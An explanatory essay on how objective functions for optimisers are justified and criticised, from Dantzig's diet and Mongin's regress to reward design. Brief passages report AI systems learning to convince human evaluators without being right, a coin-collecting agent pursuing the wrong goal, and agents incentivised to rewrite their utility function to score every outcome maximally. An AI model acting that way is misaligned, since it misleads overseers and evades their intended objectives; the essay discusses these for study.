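# Justifying and criticising the objective function given to an optimiser

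## What an objective function is and what it leaves to be decided

In mathematics, economics and computing, an objective function is a rule that gives each available option a number. An optimiser is any procedure, human or mechanical, that searches the options for the one with the best number. A delivery firm choosing routes, a pension fund dividing its money between shares and a computer fitting a neural network to photographs all face problems of this form. The search sometimes comes with a proof that no option has a better number, but the proof does not establish whether the number is worth optimising, which is what people dispute when they defend or criticise an objective.

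Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, write the standard problem as choosing x to maximise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0. The decision x is a list of numbers that the decision-maker controls, f is the objective function, and the conditions on g and h are the constraints, which limit x. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) calls a choice of x feasible if it satisfies every constraint and optimal if it makes the objective as large (or as small) as possible.

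Different fields have their own names for f. Richard Cottle's encyclopedia entry *Objective Function* lists loss function, profit function, social welfare function and several more. A loss function measures how badly something misses, so the optimiser minimises it. For example, least squares fits a straight line to data by choosing the slope and intercept that minimise the sum of squared errors. Minimising f is the same as maximising −f, as the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* points out. A reward function gives a learning agent a number at each step, and the agent learns to make the total as large as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed this way, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under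 which it holds, which suggests that we shouldn't take it for granted. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome always gets a higher number, and such numbers exist if the preferences satisfy certain axioms.

Losses, utility functions and rewards are all just numbers to an optimiser, but the numbers come from different places. A loss usually compares a prediction with data, a utility function encodes somebody's preferences, and a designer may have set a reward by hand.

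Many optimisers cannot compare all the options at once, so they start from a guess and improve it repeatedly. The path of these guesses is called the learning dynamics, and it converges if it settles on a point. Whether it converges depends on more than the objective. Suppose a learner minimises the loss x², whose slope is 2x, by repeatedly subtracting a fixed multiple of the slope from x. If the multiple is 0.1, each step turns x into 0.8x and the path settles at zero, the minimum. If it is 1, each step turns x into −x, so the learner alternates between two values forever. If it is 1.1, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and x grows in size without limit. A learner can also converge without reaching a minimum. With the loss x³, a learner that starts slightly above zero and takes small steps settles at zero, where the slope vanishes, although every negative x has a lower loss.

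### Two routes and one solver

Suppose two routes lead to the same place. Route A takes 40 minutes on average and 90 at worst. Route B takes 50 on average and 60 at worst. A simple optimiser compares one number for each route and returns the route with the smaller number. It returns A if the objective is average time and B if the objective is worst-case time. The code and travel data are the same in both runs, and neither run contains a mistake.

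Combining the average and the worst case into one score still requires someone to choose how much weight, w, to give the worst case. If the score is (1 − w) times the average plus w times the worst case, route A scores 40 + 50w and route B scores 50 + 10w. They tie at w = 1/4, and the solver returns A for any smaller w and B for any larger one. A traveller whose train leaves in 75 minutes has a reason to take B. Someone who makes the trip 200 times a year with nothing fixed at the far end has a reason to take A, which saves about 33 hours a year. These reasons for choosing w depend on the travellers' circumstances, so a better solver would not supply them.

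In practice, the choice is often made by default. According to *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024), analysts asked for the "best" vehicle routes often minimise distance or duration because those are the classical objectives. If they minimise average duration, the client gets route A even though nobody decided against route B.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a parallel hypothetical example with higher stakes. Engineers train a self-driving car to imitate human drivers and score it on its average error. One model predicts human driving slightly better on wide, easy roads, while another responds better to rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, the average can favour the first model even if it is catastrophically worse at driving safely, which is what the engineers wanted. The paper proposes giving each requirement its own threshold,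 so that better performance on easy roads cannot make up for a failure in a hazard. Applied to the two routes, a rule that no journey may exceed 75 minutes excludes A whatever its average, but the choice of 75 minutes also has to be justified.

### Dantzig and the ground rules

For a long time, large organisations planned without writing down an objective. In 1946 the mathematician George Dantzig was advising the comptroller of the U.S. Air Force when colleagues challenged him to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supply. His first model captured the technology well enough, but it had no objective function. Dantzig recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1981) that it instead had many ad hoc ground rules issued by those in authority. He used the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs to show why planners relied on such rules. Requiring that each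 man gets a job and each job gets a man places 140 restrictions on 4,900 yes-or-no variables, but still leaves 70! possible assignments, which is more than 10^100. Nobody could compare them all, so people turned to an experienced leader and did what the leader said.

By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided that the objective had to be explicit. He restated the planning problem as linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum of activity levels subject to linear equations and inequalities, and that summer he proposed the simplex method for solving it. He believed that this cured an old confusion between means and goals. He wrote that a commander asked for the goal will say it is to win the war, but when pressed for detail, a Navy man will want battleships and an Air Force general will want bombers. The bombers then become the goal, which leads to further rules about how to build them.

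Cottle (2024), a former doctoral student of Dantzig, warns in the memoir *George B. Dantzig* against crediting him with the concept of an objective function. Mathematicians had optimised functions under constraints since at least Lagrange in the eighteenth century. The new step in 1947 was to bring the idea into military planning. Dantzig claimed that before linear programming it was "not meaningful" to state general goals explicitly. This is too strong for mathematics, but more plausible for planning at that scale, where nobody could have computed anything with such a goal.

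People can inspect and dispute an explicit objective, which makes it better than a set of edicts, but it can still be a bad objective. Dantzig wrote a bad one in the early 1950s, when his doctor told him to lose weight and, by his account in *The Diet Problem* (1990), he used a computer to plan his meals. The constraints kept him under 1,500 calories a day. The objective was to feel as full as possible, which he scored as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. The resulting menu, drawn from more than 500 foods, was passable except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar, which his data source had listed as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. When he capped the cubes at three, the next menu had two pounds of bran, and when he capped bran, it had two pounds of molasses.

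Each menu solved the problem Dantzig had typed in. The vinegar came from a wrong measurement and the bouillon from a missing constraint on salt. Neither correction changed the objective, dry weight, which is a doubtful measure of fullness however many limits are added. His wife eventually devised a diet for him, using some ideas from the printouts, and he lost 22 pounds.

### Choices that come before the solving

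Laufer and colleagues trace such choices through four stages of a project: modelling, measurement, computing and application. Modelling begins with choosing how to represent the decision. An analyst setting a regulatory fine may represent the decision as one variable, an amount in dollars, and so leave out the officials and deliberation through which real fines are set. In doing so, the analyst assumes who is in control and what they may vary.

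Next the analyst sorts values into objectives and constraints. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private contractors can maximise profit subject to a required level of service in low-income neighbourhoods, or a public agency can maximise access subject to a budget. Both versions include access and money, but the resulting service can be very different, because a constraint gives no reason to do more than satisfy it. For example, a profit-maximising developer who must include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats will tend to build exactly that number. So anyone who values access beyond the required minimum has a reason to want it in the objective.

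A delivery firm simplifies measurement when it assumes that its trucks always travel the same distance per gallon. This introduces some error but spares the firm from recording speed, traffic lights and fuel grade. Analysts also approximate when they compute a solution. They often replace a hard problem with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every option the original allowed and perhaps more, so its minimum is never higher than the original's. Or they use an algorithm that guarantees a result within some factor of the best. Either can be sensible, provided someone has judged that a nearly optimal result is good enough. Finally, when the model is applied, someone decides that its answer is the right thing to do in the world.

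From these stages Laufer and colleagues draw six problems that people tend to neglect:

1. Misspecified values. A shirt company minimises the cost of textiles, and the cheapest supplier turns out to run a dangerous factory. Labour conditions appeared nowhere in the model.
2. Badly drawn decisions. PredPol, a commercial policing program, used past crime data to recommend where to send officers. Critics accused it of amplifying historical bias, and later modelling studies showed how repeated use could produce a runaway loop: each recommendation returns police to the places where they had observed crime before.
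3. Neglect of other agents. A board without union representation looks for the best use of its earnings and pays dividends; with union members on it, the same board might have raised wages.
4. Mislabelling and mismeasurement. A health-care algorithm that American providers apply to some 200 million people a year predicted future costs where the aim was to find medical need. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, it recommended extra help for too few of them.
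5. Faulty solution steps. Laufer and colleagues give no real case here, but one is easy to construct: a firm advertises an "optimal" delivery tour from an algorithm that guarantees only a tour within twice the shortest length.
6. "Optimal" as a justification. Swap "minimise" for "maximise" and the worst plan becomes the optimal one.

Any decision is optimal under some objective, such as one that scores the favoured option one and every other option zero. A person who has already settled on route A can therefore always produce a function that route A maximises. Calling the route "optimal" does nothing to justify it until the objective is named, and even then the justification is only as good as the objective.

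The six are uneven as evidence. The shirt company and the board are invented, and Laufer and colleagues do not try to count how often any of the problems occurs. The health-care case is by far the strongest, because Obermeyer and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and so could trace the bias to the choice to predict cost. The list does establish that these choices exist and that the solver makes none of them. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) now includes a question for working mathematicians about which objectives and constraints they chose, and with what real-life consequences.

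### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who objects to an optimised result may think that the objective was wrong, that the optimiser did not reach the optimum, or that a trained system does not itself pursue the objective. Only the first objection calls for the kind of justification that economists and philosophers have tried to give. The other two matter here mainly because people mistake them for the first.

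The economist George Stigler's wartime work on the cheapest adequate diet shows the difference between an objective and the search for the best answer to it. Stigler had no exact method and found by ingenuity a diet costing $39.93 a year. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days running the simplex method on his data and found one costing $39.69. The 24-cent difference is a fault in Stigler's search, but the objection that cheapness is the wrong goal for a diet applies equally to both answers.

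*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall of a trained machine-learning model into approximation error (no model in the chosen family is perfect), estimation error (the training data are finite) and optimisation error (the search stops before reaching the best model). The paper measures all three against the objective that the developer specified. A model with none of these errors would be perfect by that objective, but the objective could still poorly represent what the developer wanted.

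It is harder to judge from outside whether a trained system pursues its objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The task had always been to collect the coin, so an observer who blamed the reward would be mistaken. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how this can happen. A model that comes to search for good answers by itself may have an objective of its own, which only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. In the coin levels, going to the usual place always meant getting the coin until the researchers moved it. The safety report contrasts this with an experiment in which the fault did lie in what the feedback rewarded. Feedback on answers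 made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right.

The boundary between the objective and the training data is not perfectly sharp. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the choice of data as part of the training objective, so by their definition the coin levels were a fault in the objective. If the objective is only the rule that assigns the numbers, the rule was fine and the levels were too uniform. Either way, the fix is to vary the coin's position during training, and a new reward for collecting coins would have changed nothing.

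## Why an optimiser cannot supply its own objective

Someone has to tell a route-finding program how much the worst case matters. The program cannot make that choice itself by searching a list of possible objectives for the best one, because it would need a rule for scoring them. Whoever supplies that rule has chosen an objective for the new search.

1. An optimiser ranks options by a function f and returns the option at the top.
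2. To choose f by optimising, it has to treat functions as the options and rank them by a further function, F.
3. Either an optimiser found F in the same way, using yet another function, or F came from somewhere else.
4. A search that someone actually carries out has a beginning. So the chain of functions behind it is finite, and the function at the start of the chain came from somewhere else.

Letting f rank the candidates, itself included, does not get around step 2. Each objective comes out best by its own measure, so the ranking cannot decide between them. For example, a traveller who wants the lowest average time will choose average time as the program's objective, because it leads to route A, which has the lower average. A traveller who cares about the worst case will choose worst-case time, because it leads to route B, which has the shorter worst case.

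Any reasons for the starting function therefore have to include something besides optimising. This does not imply that the function is arbitrary or that nobody can give reasons for it.

### Hume, Robbins and Simon

David Hume made a similar argument about reasons for acting in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume concluded that this chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so people must want some things for their own sake.

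In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume called reason "the slave of the passions", meaning that we use reason to discover facts and causes, but our ends come from our desires. The argument that an optimiser cannot supply its own objective doesn't need so strong a claim. It would hold even if people could reason their way to new ends, provided that they did not do it by maximising alone.

Lionel Robbins's *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) separates ends from means in its definition of economics, which studies behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Robbins gives the example of Robinson Crusoe with a limited stock of wood. If Crusoe wants the wood only for a fire, his problem is technical, and he can solve it by knowing how to make fires. If he also wants a fence, he cannot work out how to divide the wood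 just from knowing how to make fires and fences. The division depends on how much he values each, just as the choice of route depended on the weight w.

Robbins also imagined a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher converts to a life of prayer. The rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries for church stone rises, but the economist can analyse the community in the same way as before. Economics is therefore "entirely neutral between ends". Economists still specify people's ends before analysing their behaviour. For example, *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?* (Levine, 2012) includes how players "feel" about the outcomes in its description of a game, before any analysis of what they will do.

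*Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) objects that the analysis is less neutral than it looks, because its focus on minimising cost introduces maximising wealth as an end. Robbins has a partial answer. The cost of Crusoe's fence is the fire he goes without, which has nothing to do with wealth, and Robbins thought that only a miser wants money without limit for its own sake. The objection is stronger against an analyst who counts only costs that have a price. Robbins was also deciding what economists should study, which cannot establish that nobody can reason about ends.

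Herbert Simon spent much of his career attacking the assumption that people maximise, but he still separated choosing a goal from working out how to reach it. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he called reason "wholly instrumental" (quoted in Smus's review of the book), meaning that we can at best use it to find a way to a goal, never to choose the goal. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) opens with a passage on what reason needs before it can be applied, including values to achieve and facts about the world.

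Simon's alternative to maximising was satisficing, which means searching until you find an option that is good enough. A satisficer doesn't need to rank every route, but still needs a threshold, such as 75 minutes. Simon suggested that people raise their thresholds when good options are easy to find and lower them when they are not. That explains where a particular threshold comes from, but the person still needs a rule for how far to raise or lower it.

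### A system that can rewrite its objective

A machine that can change its own code still uses its current objective to decide whether to replace that objective. Suppose it maximises f and could delete f and install g. It compares the two futures using f. If keeping f scores 10 on f and switching to g scores 2 on f, the machine keeps f, even if switching would score a million on g.

The machine will sometimes replace its objective, f, with another, g. Suppose a rich neighbour offers to raise f considerably if the machine adopts g, so that switching scores 12 on f, more than keeping f would. The machine then installs g and pursues it from then on, but it used f to decide to switch.

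Whether a machine has an incentive to change its utility function depends on how it values the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares an agent that scores future events by its present utility function with one that scores them by whatever function it will have at the time. The second agent has an incentive to install a function that gives every outcome the top score. Its objective stays the same when it does this, because it was always maximising the output of whichever function is installed. Its designer chose that objective, perhaps without noticing, when deciding how the agent would value the future.

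### Searching for a reward function

Researchers search for reward functions automatically, and the results can surprise them. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating kept it from being hungry for one time step. After it drank, thirst had a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step, and the animal could not eat while thirsty. It earned one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and nothing for drinking.

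The animal learned from a separate reward function, which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions, let animals learn from each for 75,000 steps, and compared the average fitness that resulted. The best function gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

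So a hungry animal gained 0.04 in reward by ceasing to be thirsty, although water had no direct effect on fitness. Many reward functions beat those that depended on hunger alone, and all of these better functions penalised thirst in a hungry animal. A likely reason is that the animal had to drink before it could eat, so a reward for drinking gave it earlier feedback on its progress towards eating.

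The search showed that rewarding drinking raises fitness, although nobody had written drinking into the fitness function. But it ranked the 3,240 candidate reward functions by a measure of fitness that the researchers had chosen. Some of the losing functions made drinking so rewarding that the animal neglected food, and these kept it free of thirst far more often than the winner did. If the researchers had counted steps without thirst as fitness, the same search would have picked a different winner.

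Language models have since widened the search by writing reward functions as computer code. Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, asked GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots, trained the robots on them, and gave the results back to the model so it could improve its code. On 83% of the 29 tasks, robots trained on the model's rewards did better than robots trained on human experts' rewards, according to a measure of success that people had supplied for the task. *Eureka* also used this measure to choose which rewards the model would improve.

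For some tasks nobody can write such a measure. To get a simulated car to drive well, *REvolve* (Hazra et al., 2025) asked people to watch pairs of videos and choose the better driving. The outer standard was the viewers' judgement, which needed no formula. If a language model judged the videos instead, the standard would come from its training and the instructions in its prompt.

### Whether evolution has an objective

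Singh and colleagues see animals' rewards as products of evolution, judged by how well they promote reproductive success. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think this leaves out half of what evolution does. They accept that organisms become better at living in a particular niche. But organisms also escape competition by moving into new niches, and they change the environments in which they and others live. An organism either meets the threshold for survival or doesn't, and there is no common scale for ranking grass against grasshoppers. On this view, evolution as a whole is a search without an objective.

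The argument holds whether or not evolution maximises anything. If it maximises reproductive success, then that is the outer standard, and evolution did not find it by searching. If it maximises nothing, then it is not an optimiser, and an animal's rewards come from "somewhere else", as step 4 requires. Programmers who imitate open-ended evolution still have to choose a standard, because a program that searches for novel behaviour needs a measure of how much two behaviours differ.

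Hamidi and Deacon trace an animal's rewards to the levels of temperature, acidity and so on that its body has to maintain, and trace those levels to evolution. This explains why the animal has its rewards but does not justify them. For example, a taste for sugar presumably helped our ancestors survive, but someone with diabetes has good reason to resist it.

### Mongin's regress

The discussion so far has assumed that calculation takes no time or money. In practice it takes both, so one can ask whether calculating in that way was the best decision. Answering by optimising requires another calculation, which also takes time and money, and the same question arises again. Philippe Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, calls this the infinite regress of optimisation. He finds that neither cyclical choices nor conditions on choice establish that optimising can be irrational,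 and he regards the regress as the only significant argument that it can be.

An infinite regress need not be a problem. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that if an act is intelligent only because someone planned it intelligently, the planning must itself have been planned intelligently, and so on without end, which he thought absurd. Mongin replies that a regress is harmless if it converges, meaning that some level gives an answer and every higher level leads back to the same answer. He therefore asks whether the regress of optimisation converges.

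His example is a firm that has to choose how much to produce when the wage rate, e, may vary. A rule r₁ assigns a decision to each wage. At level 1 the firm finds the rule r₁* that makes the profit U(e, r₁(e)) as large as possible at every wage. It pays programmers to do this, and running the rule r₁ costs C₁(e, r₁). At level 2 the firm takes this into account and finds, for each wage, the rule r₁ that maximises

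U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁).

Level 2 produces its own rule, r₂*, which assigns each wage a rule from level 1. Working out r₂* also has a cost, but that cost is included only at level 3, because no level's calculation includes its own cost.

Mongin then assumes that at every level, other things being equal, a rule costs more if it contains more distinct decisions. The proof also needs rules with the same number of distinct decisions to cost the same, which is a natural way to read "other things being equal". Given this assumption, he shows that the series of rules does not converge at any wage unless r₁* is constant, meaning that it prescribes the same decision at every wage. Leaving ties aside, the proof is short:

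1. Suppose r₁* is not constant, and take any wage e. The constant rule "always do r₁*(e)" leads to the same decision as r₁* at that wage, and so to the same profit. It also costs less, because it contains only one decision.
2. No other rule does better at e, since none earns more and none costs less. So level 2 replaces r₁* with this constant rule.
3. Because r₁* prescribes different decisions at different wages, level 2 picks different constant rules at different wages. So r₂* is not constant either.
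4. The same reasoning therefore applies at level 3, which replaces r₂* with the constant rule "always use r₂*(e)", and so on without end.

We can check this by hand with two wage rates. Suppose a firm can hire 10 workers, who bring in £2,000 a day before wages, or 20 workers, who bring in £3,000. The daily wage is either £80 or £120. At £80 the firm makes £1,200 with 10 workers and £1,400 with 20. At £120 it makes £800 with 10 and £600 with 20. So r₁* is to hire 20 at the low wage and 10 at the high wage.

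Programmers earn the same wage as everyone else. A rule with one decision takes one programmer-day and a rule with two takes two. Level 2 compares the following net profits:

| Rule | Net profit at £80 | Net profit at £120 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁*: 20 at the low wage, 10 at the high | 1,400 − 160 = 1,240 | 800 − 240 = 560 |
| Always 20 | 1,400 − 80 = **1,320** | 600 − 120 = 480 |
| Always 10 | 1,200 − 80 = 1,120 | 800 − 120 = **680** |
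| 10 at the low wage, 20 at the high | 1,200 − 160 = 1,040 | 600 − 240 = 360 |

Level 2 replaces r₁* with "always 20" at the low wage and with "always 10" at the high wage. Together these choices make up r₂*, which contains two distinct rules and so takes another two programmer-days. Level 3 includes the cost of that time. At the low wage, keeping r₂* would leave 1,320 − 160 = £1,160, while the fixed instruction "use 'always 20' whatever the wage" would leave 1,320 − 80 = £1,240, so level 3 rejects r₂* as well.

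But the firm hires 20 workers at the low wage and 10 at the high wage at every level, because each new rule in the proof prescribes r₁*(e) at the wage e. So in Mongin's special case the decision stays the same even though the rules never stop changing. He defines convergence by the rules, and mentions convergence of the first-level decisions only as a less plausible alternative. By that alternative his series has converged from the start, so an owner who only wants to know how many people to hire can ignore the whole regress.

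It is also odd that "always 20" counts as so little work. It is the right rule at the low wage only because someone has already worked out that 20 is the right number there, and the work of choosing the rule has not yet been counted.

The decision can change if some decisions cost more to plan than others. Suppose that a plan for 20 workers takes four programmer-days, a plan for 10 takes one, and any rule that contains both takes five. At the low wage, "always 20" now leaves £1,080 and "always 10" leaves £1,120, so level 2 hires 10 workers where level 1 hired 20. Mongin calls this kind of result meta-optimisation contradicting optimisation. "Always 10" is now the best rule at both wages, so r₂* is constant. If costs above level 1 again depend only on the number of distinct rules, the series stops there. The short proof does not cover more complicated costs, which could keep changing both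 the rule and the decision.

Mongin acknowledges another limit. In his example the wage affects the costs at every level, and he says the regress would change completely in character if it didn't.

The profit function U stays the same throughout, so the regress raises doubts only about how the firm pursues profit, not about whether it should. Even if the series had settled at level 2, the firm would still have needed a reason to maximise profit.

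### Three defences of optimising

Mongin had discussed the regress with economists and philosophers, and he replies to three things that they might say in defence of optimising.

One objection is that the regress has no bearing on whether a principle of decision is a good one. Mongin answers that a principle should be reflectively coherent, meaning that it should lead to the same conclusion whether we apply it only to a situation or also to our own use of the principle. He allows that coherence may not matter to an economist who only wants to predict behaviour. He compares using an incoherent principle to trying to spread tolerance by killing the intolerant, but this makes his case look stronger than it is. Killing people defeats the purpose of tolerance, whereas the firm with equal planning costs still hires the right number of workers and only pays too much for advice.

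Another defence is that people only reason through a few levels, so the question has no answer. One of Mongin's replies is that infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough. This is true, but it wouldn't help the firm above, because each level costs at least one more day's pay, and at the low wage the nineteenth level would run at a loss. Mongin also notes that people who accept that coherence matters, but say we cannot find out whether optimising is coherent, make their own defence of optimising impossible to settle.

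His best reply concerns the economist describing the agent. Suppose the economist says that people optimise up to level n and then stop. Either they fail to optimise beyond that level, in which case the theory isn't really one of optimising, or they optimise there without knowing it. If they do so without knowing it, the economist has to assume costs at the higher levels, and the regress starts again. This reply works against an economist who says that people optimise at every level, but it has little force against one who says only that they come close enough for the theory to be useful.

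The remaining defence is that every principle of decision leads to a regress, so the regress is no objection to optimising in particular. Mongin replies that this would only make optimising as badly justified as its rivals, and he denies that the rivals do equally badly. A firm could optimise up to some level and, at every level above it, keep the rule from the level below. The series then settles because the firm has chosen to keep the same rule. He admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. The firm also has to decide where to stop, and it cannot do so by optimising without starting the regress again. A manager could still have a good reason to stop at level 1, such as that more analysis has rarely helped in the past.

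Mongin says that the argument works if the burden of proof lies with whoever thinks that optimising is always rational, though he does not claim to have proved an impossibility theorem. His position seems right, and it is enough to show that "we optimised" is an incomplete defence even of the means.

### Reasoning about ends

Some philosophers think that the division between given ends and calculated means is a mistake. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), argues that the principle of taking the means to your ends cannot stand alone. Suppose someone wants to save a tooth but avoids the dentist out of fear. We want to call him irrational, but if his end is whatever moves him most, then his end was to avoid the dentist, and he achieved it. To say that he went wrong, we need to distinguish what he has reason to pursue from what he in fact pursues. Korsgaard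 concludes that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if there are also principles about which ends to adopt.

A follower of Hume can reply that the man's end is what he wants on the whole, when he is calm, and that his fear made him act against it. This explains how he can make a mistake, but not why his calm desires should have authority over his fear, which is Korsgaard's question. Her argument implies that someone defending an objective can justify an action as "the best way to reach our goal" only if there was reason to have the goal. That agrees with the argument about optimisers. Korsgaard differs from Hume on whether reason can supply such a goal.

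David Wiggins described one way in which people reason about ends in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975). For someone who wants a satisfying career or a delightful evening, the difficulty is usually to work out what would count as one, given what is possible for them, rather than to find the means to a clear goal. Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). We specify an end by replacing it with a more definite one, adding what, where, when or for whom, so that achieving the definite end is a way of achieving the vague one. Then we check how well it fits with our other ends, and may revise any of them.

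For example, a city council that wants good public transport might specify that every resident can reach a hospital within 45 minutes without a car. When the council sees that this would take all the evening buses away from night-shift workers, it may realise that good transport also meant being able to get home from work, and revise the specification. The council has then learned something about its goal without assigning numbers to the competing versions.

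The council was not maximising overall fit among its ends, because it had no function for fit to use when it decided. Anyone can write such a function afterwards, as with route A. If someone had supplied a formula for fit in advance, the council would have been optimising, and the formula would have needed its own justification.

A more serious difficulty is that specification can lead different people to different conclusions. Another council could start from the same vague end, reason just as carefully, and decide that good transport means a cheap fare for every journey. Richardson's method lets each council explain its choice to the other and hear objections, but it does not guarantee that they will agree.

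The traveller with a train to catch was reasoning in this way when he specified "getting there quickly" as arriving within 75 minutes.

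## Tracing an objective back to the purpose it serves

People defending an objective usually start by naming something it helps to bring about. For example, a bus company might say that it minimises waiting times to get more people onto buses, and that it wants more people on buses to keep cars out of the city. Each step claims that the further purpose is worth having and that pursuing the objective brings it about. A critic can ask what is good about fewer cars, and then ask the same about the answer, but the answers have to stop somewhere, as Hume said of exercise and health. The company can check the claim about cause and effect. If it shortens the waits and no more people ride, its defence fails even if having fewer cars in the city is worthwhile.

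An end is something people want for itself, and a means is something they want for what it leads to. In *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) points out that a chess player protects the queen only because this helps them win. The designer of a chess program can therefore give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, with no points for keeping the queen.

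It is usually harder to tell means from ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She could have chosen them for the taste, in which case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, or for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

### From a list of wishes to a few measurements

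In August 2026, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a procedure for people who are not experts in machine learning. The designer lists everything that the task seems to require and asks why each item matters. The answers may add more basic purposes to the list, and the designer keeps asking until these purposes cover everything on the original list. The approach draws on Ralph Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), which advises people to decide what they value before they look at the options. The designer then finds something measurable to stand for each purpose. Shi and Knox give this example for driving:

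| First thoughts | Purposes behind them | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise collisions, minimise passenger discomfort | Peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), passenger satisfaction |

Asking why each objective matters improves the list of objectives. A car told to avoid construction would detour around roadworks even if they were delaying nobody, while a car told to minimise travel time would drive past them. But saving time is often a means to something else too. A traveller whose train leaves in 75 minutes gains little by reaching the station in 50 minutes instead of 60. The designer of a car for many passengers may still have to settle for "minimise time", because the passengers have different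 reasons for hurrying.

The measurements are easier to fault. Peak acceleration is very high in a crash, but it also rises when a car brakes hard to avoid one. So a car that squeezes past a cyclist without slowing down scores better than one that stops. If a measurement is easy to game, Shi and Knox suggest using several, chosen so that a car could do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. Here the designer could also measure the distance the car keeps from other road users.

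The next step is to shorten the list, because measurements cost money and some of them overlap. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An outcome counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes on the diagram and all its direct causes are covered. Suppose passenger satisfaction depends only on trip duration and hard braking, which cost $1 each per trip to record, while a passenger survey costs $5. The designer can then drop the survey and spend $2. On a large diagram there are too many combinations to check by hand, but Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest set of measurements that covers the list is a standard network problem, which known algorithms solve quickly.

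This step relies on the diagram being right. If passengers also care about the temperature in the car and the diagram has no arrow for it, the objective will leave it out. The designer has also just traced means back to ends, but now replaces an end, satisfaction, with two of its causes because they are easier to measure. This substitution does no harm if the final score reflects how the causes affect satisfaction. But the procedure gives each hard braking the same weight, and passengers may mind the fifth much more than the first.

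### Two answers and the weights they allow

To set the weights, the designer asks someone to compare pairs of invented trips. Suppose three outcomes remain: minutes, dollars and hard brakings. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so we can give a minute a weight of 1. Let d be the number of minutes that a dollar is worth, and b the number that a hard braking is worth. The car then minimises

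minutes + d × dollars + b × hard brakings.

A passenger states two preferences:

1. She prefers a 30-minute trip with a $5 toll to a 40-minute trip with no toll, if the braking is the same. So 30 + 5d < 40, which means that d is less than 2.
2. She prefers a 40-minute trip with one hard braking to a 30-minute trip with three, if the cost is the same. So 40 + b < 30 + 3b, which means that b is more than 5.

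Neither weight is negative, so d can be anything from 0 up to 2, and b can be anything above 5. Some choices come out the same for any weights in these ranges. For example, a 40-minute trip that costs $2 and has no hard braking scores 40 + 2d, while a 38-minute trip that costs $1 and has one instance of hard braking scores 38 + d + b. The smoother trip wins if b is more than 2 + d, which is always true because 2 + d is less than 4 and b is more than 5.

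For other choices the range matters. A trip of 30 minutes for $6 beats one of 36 minutes for $2, with the same braking, only if d is less than 1.5. With d = 1 the car takes the expensive road, and with d = 1.8 it takes the cheap one. Both weights fit everything the passenger said, so the designer can't justify either road from her answers. The designer needs another answer from her or some other reason.

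The procedure chooses each new question so that either answer removes a large part of the remaining range. For example, asking whether she would pay $5 to save five minutes shows whether d is above or below 1. The number of questions grows a little faster than the number of outcomes, and each tenfold gain in precision adds roughly the same number again. The designer still ends up with a range of weights, but a narrow one.

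Shi and Knox guarantee that the answers will never conflict, but only by asking questions that earlier answers leave open. The procedure therefore can't detect whether someone would answer differently tomorrow, and one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights. It also assumes that outcomes can be weighted and added up. No value of d describes the traveller with a train to catch unless the designer adds an outcome such as "arrived too late".

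Shi and Knox did not test the framework on any task or with any users. They prove that their method for choosing measurements finds the cheapest set, and they take the limits on the number of questions from earlier mathematical work. So there is no evidence yet that non-experts can follow the procedure or that it leads to better objectives.

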